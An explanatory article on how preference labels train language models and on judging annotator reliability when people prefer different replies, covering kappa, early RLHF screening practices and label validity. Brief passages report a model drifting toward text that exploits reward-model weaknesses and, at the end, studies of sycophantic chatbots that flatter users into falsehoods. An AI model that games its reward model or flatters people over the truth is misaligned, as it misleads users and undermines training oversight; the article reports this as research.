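# Reliability of Human Annotators in Preference-Based Training When People Prefer Different Outputs

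## How preference labels train a model and what it means for an annotator to be reliable

Developers train language models partly on human choices. An annotator, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary chatbot user, reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a preference label. The developer gathers many thousands of these labels and uses them to shift the model towards the kind of reply that people pick. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

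A label is only worth learning from if the annotator actually looked at the replies. Developers have therefore tried for years to identify reliable annotators, mostly by checking whether they agree with each other. Agreement is a sensible check when the aim is one model for everybody, but much less so when the model should adapt to each user, because two careful people may then choose different replies and both be right.

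The method in its modern form goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train software agents on tasks where success is hard to define with a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred, usually within three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train the backflip. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the same idea to text, and the release of ChatGPT made the method famous. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF is now one of several training stages that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. AI-written labels have replaced some human labels, but Lambert says the leading laboratories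 still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One reply, two sentences long, recommends blotting the stain and then soaking the shirt in cold water with detergent. The other gives the same advice in eight steps, explains why hot water is a bad idea, and adds what to do if the stain is a day old. Both are accurate. Three annotators must choose between them. Ana and Ben read both replies. Ana, who wants to get on with the washing, chooses the brief one, and Ben, who likes to know why a method works, chooses the detailed one. Cal reads neither and clicks at random to get through the batch. All three produce the same kind of record, which consists of a prompt, two replies and a choice.

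Collecting such records is the first of the three steps of RLHF. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers took Reddit posts, sampled several summaries of each (some from the model in training, some from other sources), and sent pairs of summaries to human evaluators. Other projects replace the plain choice with a scale of up to eight levels, from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, though developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice before training. Lambert notes that the chosen reply is only the better of the two shown, and that both may be right or both wrong.

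In the second step the developer fits a reward model, which is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. For a prompt x and a reply y, that number is the score r(x, y). The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

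Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the brief reply scores 1.2 and the detailed one 0.2, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that an annotator picks the brief reply is σ(1), or about 73%. That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 95% when the brief reply scores 3 points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings is used to estimate each player's chance of winning.

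Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions match the labels as well as possible. For each label, the training program computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will choose the brief reply, the loss is 0.31 for Ana, who chose it, and 1.31 for Ben, who chose the other reply, so Ben's label changes the scores more. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own.

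The third step is to train the language model itself. It generates replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Left alone, this tends to go wrong, since the language model can drift towards odd text that happens to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The usual remedy, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out, is to maximise the expected score minus a penalty:

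expected r(x, y) − τ × (divergence of the trained model from the starting model)

The divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for that distance. This step uses no new human judgement. It trains the language model using whatever the reward model learned from the labels, including Cal's clicks.

### One score for everybody, or one for each user

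The formula gives each reply a single score, which is the same for Ana and Ben. If a fraction p of the annotators chose the brief reply, and the reward model is free to fit this one pair exactly, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). If three in four annotators chose the brief reply, the difference is 1.10. If Ana and Ben cast one vote each, for different replies, the difference is 0, so the reward model scores the two replies equally. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same outcome when one user prefers a formal reply and another prefers a casual one. The shared score averages the two signals and satisfies neither user.

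A group of annotators like Cal, who always answers at random, would also produce a difference of 0, because the model treats disagreement as noise. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the Bradley-Terry model fits a noisy or unreliable labeller, someone who has the shared scores in mind but sometimes picks the lower-scored reply. On that reading, a split vote means that the replies are about equally good and people are unsure which to choose. It doesn't allow for two people who each firmly prefer a different reply. Christiano and colleagues explicitly allowed for noise by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%, however far apart the scores are.

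According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the standard practice is to merge annotators' labels by majority vote or a similar rule before fitting the reward model. With a majority vote, the reply that most annotators chose becomes the label for that item (the majority label), and the training data omits the other votes.

A personalised reward model adds one argument to the score. In place of r(x, y) it has r(x, y, u), where u stands for the user, and the rest of the formula stays as it was:

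P(user u prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁, u) − r(x, y₂, u))

The brief reply's score can now be 2 points higher than the other reply's for Ana and 2 points lower for Ben. The model then predicts that Ana picks the brief reply 88% of the time and Ben 12% of the time. The shared score could express only the average, 50%. Depending on the method, u is an identifier, a learned summary of the person, or some of the person's earlier choices. The last option is appealing because new users keep arriving, and a developer would rather infer a newcomer's taste from a few past choices than retrain a model for each one (*Using Context Is Not Enough*, 2026).

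Personalisation also changes how much a bad label can affect the scores. In a pool of thousands of annotators, Cal's clicks mostly cancel out and add a little noise. But in r(x, y, u) with u set to Cal, those clicks are the only direct evidence of what Cal wants.

### Reliability and validity

The word "reliable" has an ordinary sense, as in "Ana is reliable", and a technical one from measurement theory. In the technical sense, a measurement is reliable if repeating it would give the same result, provided that the thing measured has not changed. A measurement is valid if it captures what it was meant to capture. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) sums up reliability with the question "can it be repeated?" and validity with the question "is it right?"

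Their simplest example is height. Ruler readings vary a little because the angle slips or the marks are coarse, but they don't lean high or low, so the average of many readings settles on the true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men by more. Someone who adds three centimetres would presumably add the same three centimetres next week, so the reports may be very consistent and still be wrong, and averaging them won't remove the error. The proviso about change matters too, because adults slowly get shorter, so two accurate readings taken at different times may differ.

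A researcher can repeat a measurement by asking the same person again, which measures test–retest reliability, or by asking a different person, which measures inter-rater reliability. The second method is far more common in data work because no one has to return, but it assumes that both people are measuring the same quantity. That is reasonable when two doctors judge the same scan, because they are both assessing one patient's health. The assumption fails for Ana and Ben if the developer wants to know what each user prefers. Each label then measures a different person's preference, so the difference between them is not measurement error.

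In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn that agreement does not prove validity even where a right answer exists, because annotators can all misread the instructions in the same way. They add in a footnote that agreement is not necessarily meaningful when the task is to state a preference. Among the problems annotations can have, they distinguish error, where the annotator did not follow the instructions, from subjectivity, where the annotation depends on the annotator's own values, beliefs or feelings. Cal is an example of error, and Ana and Ben are examples of subjectivity.

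A label's validity depends on its purpose. The same choice by Ana may be an excellent measure of what she wants and a poor measure of what the average user wants. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should ask whether labels record preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

One of the two measures researchers commonly use to compare annotators is the agreement rate, the share of items on which both annotators gave the same answer. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) compute it for a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians, A and C, each classify 20 fetal heart rate recordings as normal or abnormal.

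| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

They agree on 6 + 11 = 17 recordings out of 20, an agreement rate of 85%. Some of that would have happened anyway. A marks 30% of the recordings as abnormal and C marks 45%, so if each had handed out those verdicts blindly, both would have said "abnormal" on 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of the recordings and "normal" on 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5%. Blind agreement comes to 52%. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

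κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* defines kappa as the proportion of agreement after the removal of chance agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The figure depends slightly on how chance is defined. For the same table, Vanbelle and colleagues get 0.70 if they assume the blind obstetricians toss fair coins, and 0.68 if they assume the two share one rate of abnormal verdicts.

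The correction for chance agreement matters a lot when one answer is much more common than the other. Two annotators who each choose the longer reply nine times in ten, without reading and independently of each other, will agree on about 82% of items but have a kappa of about 0, because chance alone would produce that much agreement.

In a simple example, Ana, Ben and Cal each choose between a brief and a detailed reply to 100 questions. Ana always chooses the brief reply, and Ben always chooses the detailed one. Real people are less single-minded, but this extreme case is easy to compute. Ana and Ben never agree, while Ana and Cal agree on about 50 items by chance, so the agreement rate makes Cal look like a better match for Ana than Ben is. Kappa doesn't help, because the expected chance agreement between Ana and Ben is 0, which makes their kappa 0, and the kappa for Ana and Cal is also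 about 0.

A majority vote makes things worse. Ana and Ben disagree on every question, so Cal's random click decides the majority label all 100 times. A developer who ranked the three by how often they match the majority would put Cal first with a perfect record, while Ana and Ben, who read everything, would each match it about half the time. On every question, the vote overrules one carefully considered label and puts Cal's random one into the training data as the consensus. The developer would need something other than agreement with the majority to distinguish Cal from the annotator who loses the vote.

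## How early RLHF projects checked their annotators

Between 2019 and 2023, a few projects worked out how to collect preference labels for language models, and each had to decide which annotators to trust. Most judged annotators by their agreement with the researchers or with other annotators, which suited their aim of training one model for everybody.

### Benchmark items chosen by consensus

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, recruited the annotators and handled quality control.

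Scale first taught a few annotators it already trusted to do the task, using written instructions and the researchers' own examples. These annotators labelled a large set of items, and Scale kept the items on which several of them agreed as a benchmark. It mixed these benchmark items (an early form of what developers now call golden questions) into the freelancers' ordinary work. Scale continually estimated how well each freelancer did on the benchmark, adjusted the share of benchmark items accordingly, and removed people who did badly. At first freelancers could not tell the benchmark items from the others, because the same version of the model had written both. As training changed the model, its new outputs began to look different from the benchmark items.

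The researchers later checked the labels for two of the tasks. Two researchers labelled 100 items that five annotators had each already labelled. The table gives the chance that two people picked the same output out of four.

| Who is compared | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two annotators | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and an annotator | 44% | 38% |
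| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The margins are ±2 points for pairs of annotators and ±5 for pairs that include a researcher. The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and annotators, but the table in its appendix lists those figures for pairs of annotators. After a correction for chance like the one in Cohen's kappa, 62% becomes 0.49 and 38% becomes 0.17.

The bottom row is the most informative, where two researchers who had helped design the task and were trying to do it honestly still chose different outputs about four times in ten. An annotator who disagreed with one of them might have been careless, or might have agreed with the other.

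Ziegler and colleagues warned that problem annotators were hard to detect quickly. Each of the four summaries usually had some flaw, so annotators had to decide which flaw mattered most, and honest people disagree about that. The researchers suggested asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a summary, because two people who disagree about the worst flaw may still accept that the other has found a real one. They had already tried ratings from 1 to 10, but those were harder to check. Good annotators used the scale differently from one another, and when most scores were 7 or 8, a simple strategy could get past the filter.

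On the summaries, annotators agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. The margins of error are too wide for this to be strong evidence alone, but the trained model's behaviour supports it. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers suspected that some annotators mostly checked for copying, which is quick to do and a fair guide to accuracy, since a copied sentence is usually true. Quality control did not catch this shortcut, and a benchmark built from the consensus of trusted annotators can't expose a shortcut that those annotators also take.

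### Training annotators to match the researchers

OpenAI's next summarisation project tied annotators' choices more closely to the researchers' judgments. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* defines its goal as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". The researchers could not make enough comparisons themselves, so they hired annotators to choose as a researcher would.

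The researchers first did many comparisons themselves, discussed their disagreements and wrote instructions. New annotators then went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. During the main work, annotators wrote down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities. They then compared the summaries on a nine-point confidence scale.

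Most comparisons went to only one annotator, but 10–20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool. The team used this pool to compare annotators and show them where they disagreed, but called the resulting statistics "crude measures of quality". Researchers also labelled some comparisons themselves, ran a chat room, held office hours, and fired the lowest performers.

On the subset with the most researcher labels, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). Given those margins, annotators matched researchers about as well as researchers matched one another. Across the full training data, annotators agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. Each choice was between two summaries, so chance agreement was 50%.

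The agreement rate depended heavily on the comparisons. It ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest, so an annotator who happened to get more hard pairs would look worse than an equally skilled colleague. Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussing them may have corrected some mistakes, but it also gave the researchers a chance to settle on a common standard, and the percentage does not separate the two effects.

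Annotators' standards can also shift over months of work. To check for this, the team put the same kind of comparison into most batches, pairing a summary from an early version of the model with the Reddit poster's own summary. Annotators chose each at a roughly constant rate, which is reassuring about the group as a whole. But individual annotators might still have changed in ways that cancelled out, for example if one had come to favour longer summaries and another shorter ones.

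### Removing low-agreement annotators did not help

The same team tried to clean its data after collection, but this generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but keeping them was still better than dropping them. Excluding annotators with lower agreement rates "did not help".

This result matters because ranking annotators by agreement assumes that those with low agreement supply bad labels, in which case removing them should improve the reward model. One explanation is that mediocre labels are still useful. Someone who agrees with the researchers on 65% of comparisons agrees almost twice as often as they disagree, so even if every disagreement is a mistake, removing that person discards more good labels than bad ones. Another explanation is that some low-agreement annotators worked carefully but had different tastes or harder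 comparisons. Both probably played a part.

This evidence is weak. The researchers reported the result in one sentence, without figures. They had also screened people during training and fired the weakest, so they may already have removed anyone like Cal, who clicked at random in the earlier example. They also tested a shared reward model, in which other people's labels dilute one person's errors.

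Filtering can still change the data a great deal. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed annotators with highly inconsistent answers, rather than those who disagreed with others, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't contradict the summarisation result, because labels can change a lot without becoming more accurate. The OpenAI team measured how well a reward model predicted choices, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much the combined labels changed.

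### Screening before hiring

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, extended RLHF from summaries to the wide range of requests that customers sent to its models. Some of these touched on sensitive subjects, so the company wanted annotators who would notice harmful content. It hired about 40 contractors and used four criteria to choose those who would produce the training data:

- agreement with the researchers on which texts were sensitive;
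- agreement with the researchers on how to rank several model outputs;
- the quality of the candidate's own answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7;
- the candidate's own account of the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% for both kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, then made the final choice by judgement. They acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) cites that sentence and the cutoffs as signs that the annotators' role was to extend the designers' judgement, one of several roles an annotator can have.

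The screened contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points) after they were hired. OpenAI also recruited a second group from the same suppliers to see whether the model would please people who had not shaped it. This group took no screening test, and its labels were kept out of the training data. Its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), slightly more than the screened contractors, so the screening did not produce a group with unusually high agreement.

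To save money, the InstructGPT team had most comparisons labelled by only one annotator. The researchers noted that collecting several labels per comparison would help to find cases where annotators disagree, and where one model is therefore unlikely to suit them all. They suggested that future models might adapt to the preferences of particular groups.

Anthropic took a different approach in the same year, when it trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless. Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies well, so they read samples of the annotators' writing, which was easier than checking their choices. They concentrated on roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept working with those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They largely let the annotators decide what counted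 as helpful or harmful.

When the researchers later compared choices on about 320 examples, they agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. If chance agreement is 50%, that is a kappa of about 0.26, against 0.54 for the 77% agreement in the summarisation project. Yet the largest reward model trained on these labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. The researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the result would make sense if differences between individual annotators partly cancelled out in the pooled labels. In the summarisation project, taking the most common of three labels for each comparison similarly raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This effect is useful for a shared model, but a personalised reward model needs some of the individual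 differences that pooling removes.

Selecting annotators for their writing avoids a direct test of agreement, but it can still favor certain tastes, because people who write long, elaborate messages may also like long, elaborate replies.

Meta went back to agreement tests for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), one test had 42 questions, and candidates had to agree with the team's criteria on 80% of the answers. Another had 31 questions about grading and ranking replies, and candidates had to match the team's preferences on at least 27 (87%). The successful candidates helped produce a dataset of more than 1.4 million comparisons. Safe RLHF, another 2023 project, checked agreement on finished labels and accepted batches that reached 90%.

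Meta's developers also excluded from the safety data every comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, reasoning that people would prefer the safer reply. That may well be the right policy for a public chatbot, but it replaces a record of what someone chose with an assumption about what people in general prefer. A reward model trained on the remaining data can't learn where that assumption is wrong.

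The agreement figures from these projects are not directly comparable. Agreeing on the best of four outputs is harder than agreeing on the better of two, and some figures compare annotators with researchers while others compare annotators with each other. The figures can also omit comparisons in which people had no clear preference. The summarisation team excluded those where either person was indifferent, and Anthropic kept only those where the preference was stronger than the weakest level. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets rarely let annotators express indifference, since it seems to convey nothing useful about the two replies.

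### Why an agreement screen also selects for taste

All the projects with an agreement test treated someone else's choice as the correct answer. Scale's freelancers were judged against the consensus of trusted annotators, and applicants to OpenAI and Meta against the developers' view. Each mismatch lowered the candidate's score, whatever its cause.

Suppose researchers who like brief replies test candidates on 100 pairs of replies and require them to match the researchers' choices at least 75% of the time. In 60 pairs, one reply is plainly better. The other 40 pairs set a good brief reply against an equally good detailed one. Ana, who likes brief replies, scores 100%. Ben reads just as carefully but likes detail, so he matches the researchers only on the 60 plain pairs and scores 60%. Dan likes brief replies but reads only 60 of the 100 pairs and guesses the rest. He can expect to match the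 researchers on the 60 he reads and half of the 40 he guesses, for a score of 80%.

Cal, who guesses throughout, scores about 50% and fails. Ben also fails, even though he is careful, because he has the wrong taste. Dan is fairly careless but passes because his taste is right. At this cutoff, Ben fails whenever more than 25 of the 100 pairs depend on brevity. On Meta's 31-question test, five such questions would have been enough to fail him.

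Nobody in these projects tested whether rejected candidates had been careful, so it is unknown how often screening excluded careful people because of their preferences. The researchers' own agreement rate suggests that the risk was real. On the summarisation project they agreed with each other 73% of the time, which would have put a typical researcher just under the 75% cutoff that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT, although the tasks were different and the comparison is rough. However, InstructGPT's screened annotators agreed with each other less than the unscreened group did. If the screening had selected strongly for one taste, they would probably have agreed more. The screening may have been too loose to have much effect, or the two groups may have labelled items of different difficulty.

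The choice of test questions matters as much as the cutoff. *Llama 2* reports that annotators agreed more when the two replies clearly differed in quality. Similarly, Meta's safety reward model predicted 94% of annotators' choices on Meta's own safety test data when they had called one reply significantly better, but only 55% when they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. A screening test made of pairs with an obvious winner would mostly measure attention, whereas a candidate's score on close pairs depends much more on whether they share the team's taste.

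The early screening was still defensible. The copying episode showed what can happen when annotators settle on their own standard, and a developer who has decided how one shared model should behave may want annotators who apply that decision. Rejecting Ben does little harm in that case, but it does much more if the developer later uses the same pool to train a personalised model. The pool will contain few people with Ben's taste, and the high agreement among those who remain will make users look more alike than they are.

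### What projects disclose today

The best recent evidence on disclosure comes from *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), in which Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The papers appeared between 2018 and 2025 in the main conferences and journal of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the leading society for research on language and computing. The researchers used a language model to extract the details, after first checking it on 72 tasks. It matched the agreed answers just under 80% of the time, about as often as two human readers matched each other.

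| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper reports it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines, released in full | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training of annotators | 18.7% |

Readers can therefore usually find out where the annotators came from, but seldom how the researchers prepared them. Without a description of the training and guidelines, a reader can't tell whether annotators agreed 80% of the time because they independently liked the same replies or because they had learned the same rules. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that studies in which people judge model outputs, the kind closest to preference labelling, report less than studies that build datasets. Reporting improved between 2018 and 2021 and then levelled off, even though the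 society introduced a checklist for authors in 2022.

For papers that describe quality control, the audit records attention checks, golden questions, repeated questions and the removal of bad annotators as a single yes-or-no item, so its totals don't show how many projects asked the same person the same question twice. The audit gives more detail on disagreement. Among papers on subjective or social topics that asked for ratings on a scale, half settled disagreements by majority vote, and a quarter kept the spread of answers.

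The researchers caution that projects may have run checks their papers don't mention, and that their keyword search probably favoured papers that take annotation seriously, so the true reporting rates may be lower. The audit covers academic papers, not AI companies' technical reports. The leading laboratories have a commercial reason to say little, since Lambert observes that they treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which comes from outside those laboratories, puts the noise in many preference datasets above 20% and argues that existing methods of managing annotation quality have difficulty with preference labels. If the 20% figure is based on disagreement between labels, some of the supposed noise will be differences in taste.

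Open projects that use AI-written labels still cite agreement rates to justify them. *TaP* (2025) presents a method for generating preference data automatically and tests it on 300 prompts, each with a pair of replies. Human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, language models did so more than 90% of the time, and agreement between a human and a model reached 90.33%. *TaP* concludes that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. These results are decent evidence that the labels match a shared standard, but much weaker evidence that they match individual preferences, because a model that always gave the most popular answer would also score well while getting every minority preference wrong.

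According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), developers commonly retrain annotators who fall below the required standard or filter out their low-quality data. The paper also notes that preference data often has no true label to check against, and that the effect of label quality on the finished model can be hard to measure.

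## What a correct label is when people want different replies

A developer who calls a preference label wrong is comparing it with some standard. For Ana's choice of the brief reply about the wine stain, that standard could be the company's idea of a good reply, a fact (such as whether the advice is safe for cotton), the choice most users would make, or what Ana herself wants. A label can meet some of these standards and fail others. If the company favours detail, most users like brevity and both replies are accurate, then Ana's label is wrong by the company's standard but correctly reflects what she and most users prefer. Accuracy can't decide whether her label is right, because neither reply has a factual error.

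### Extension, evidence and authority

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* classifies annotation by the annotators' role. In the role it calls extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. An error is then any choice the designers would not have made, and designers who notice one have no reason to let it stand. If the designers wanted brevity, Ben made a mistake in choosing the detailed reply, even though he chose carefully.

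Annotators can also supply evidence, which gives designers who disagree with them a reason to reconsider. Some of that evidence concerns facts, such as which of two medicine doses is safe. An annotator who picks the unsafe dose is wrong, even if every other annotator picked it too. Other evidence concerns what a community thinks, and whether an answer can be wrong then depends on the wording of the question. An annotator who answers "would most people find this offensive?" is predicting other people's views and can be wrong. But when members of a representative sample answer "do you find this offensive?", they are more like respondents in a poll. A minority answer isn't a mistake, and a developer who dropped it would misrepresent the sample's views. For such questions, the paper advises developers to keep the share of people who gave each answer rather than reduce it to a yes or no.

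When annotators serve as an authority, designers must follow their choices because of who the annotators are. The paper applies this role to questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance in a political controversy. The annotators would be a randomly chosen group that represents the public, and the paper compares this group to a small legislature. There is no correct answer independent of the group's decision, but a member can still vote for an option they did not intend. Members asked about harmfulness, for example, must also apply a reasonable view of harmfulness rather than judge some other quality. Being hired by a company does not by itself give a single annotator authority over the public.

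A user who labels replies for her own assistant doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, which deals with designers and populations. Her label could be evidence about a population of one, or a decision that is hers to make. If she later regrets her choice, the label may have been wrong as evidence, because she misjudged what she wanted, but it was valid as a decision when she made it. If she selected the wrong reply by accident, the label is wrong on both readings because it doesn't record her choice.

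| What the label should match | What counts as an error | Who can show the error |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's standard | A choice the developer would not have made | The developer |
| A fact | A false judgement, even a unanimous one | Anyone with better evidence |
| What most people prefer | A wrong prediction about others, or a false report of one's own view in a poll | Someone who surveys the population; for a false report, the respondent |
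| What this person prefers | A choice that does not reflect this person's preference | Directly, only this person |

Many instructions leave annotators to guess which row applies. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and *Three Models* points out that they could have read this as a question about company policy, their own values or the community's values. It calls the result fragmentation and suggests that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree. A label collected under such instructions may be correct by the annotator's standard but not by the developer's, and the record doesn't show which standard the annotator used.

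### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, ask developers to choose openly between descriptive and prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation asks people for their own views and treats the answers as survey responses. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one view, which the developer sets out in written guidelines. A researcher who studies beliefs about hate speech needs the descriptive kind, while a company that enforces a content policy needs annotators to follow the policy. They think either can be right for its purpose, but they object to datasets whose makers never decided, because the labels are neither an interpretable record of a range of beliefs nor a consistent application of one.

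They illustrated the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table gives the average agreement within each group and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Question and instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
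| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group had an objective-sounding question and a definition, yet its members agreed no more than people who had simply reported their feelings, presumably because they fell back on their own views. The detailed guidelines produced the agreement, so the 94% shows that people can apply a rule consistently, not whether the rule is a good one. The same annotator could also give the same answer about the same post and be right in the first group but wrong in the second.

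Labels for a personalised reward model are descriptive, but they must also record who holds each view. A survey only has to count how many people hold it. If a clerical error swapped all of Ana's labels with all of Ben's, the survey totals would stay the same, but each user would get an assistant trained on the other's preferences.

### Correct for one person on one occasion

A label of personal taste can still be wrong. Ana can hit the wrong button, or get bored and click at random, as Cal does. She can also skim the brief reply, think it recommends hot water when it warns against it, and reject it for that reason. In each case the label is wrong because it doesn't match what Ana wants from these two replies, which is the only standard that applies.

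In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) define rater error in a way that suits this case, although they devised the definition to test AI systems that replace human raters. Each rater has a stable response set, which contains the options they would consistently endorse when working carefully. A rater makes an error when the options they actually endorse differ from that set. Two raters can have different stable sets for the same item, so both can be right while they disagree, and either can still make a mistake. Guerdan and colleagues assume that all raters are equally error-prone to keep the mathematics simple, so their model would need changing to distinguish Ana from Cal.

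A person's preferences may also vary with the occasion. Ana wants two sentences when wine is soaking into her shirt, but might want eight steps when she files her taxes. She may also come to like detail after a year of doing her own repairs. A later choice that differs from an earlier one doesn't show that the earlier one was wrong. The narrowest claim a label can support is that this person preferred this reply to that one, for this prompt, at this time. A developer who reads Ana's label as "Ana likes brief replies" is generalising, and if that turns out to be false, the label may still be correct.

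Only Ana can report directly that she misclicked. A reviewer who likes brief replies may suspect a misclick when she picks a long one, but the same reviewer would also suspect Ben, who chose the long reply on purpose. Other people have only indirect evidence, such as how fast she clicked or what she chose on similar items. Ana's own report can also be unreliable, since a week later she may not remember why she chose as she did.

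### When someone prefers a false but flattering reply

Suppose Ben tells a chatbot that he always washes wine stains in hot water and asks whether that is right. One reply praises his good sense, and the other politely says that heat can set the stain. Ben chooses the praise. His label is wrong as a judgement of fact, but whether it correctly records what he wants depends on why he chose it. If he believed the praise, he wanted the correct answer but failed to pick it, and he would probably switch if someone told him. If he knew the praise was false and enjoyed it anyway, the label accurately records his preference.

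People often rate flattery highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality than the alternative. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so their choice reflected a real preference for something other than usefulness.

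Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%. But participants in their user studies found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. This is limited evidence that people prefer falsehoods, because the participants discussed policy questions and got feedback on emails, and never saw the accuracy test. They may have disliked the accurate version's manner without rejecting any true statement.

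But neither of Naveed and Fain's flattering versions got better ratings than the ordinary one, and in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) participants, if anything, liked a more flattering chatbot less than the standard one. That paper attributes this to companies having already tuned their models to the amount of flattery users like. If so, users don't want more flattery but would miss some of what they get now.

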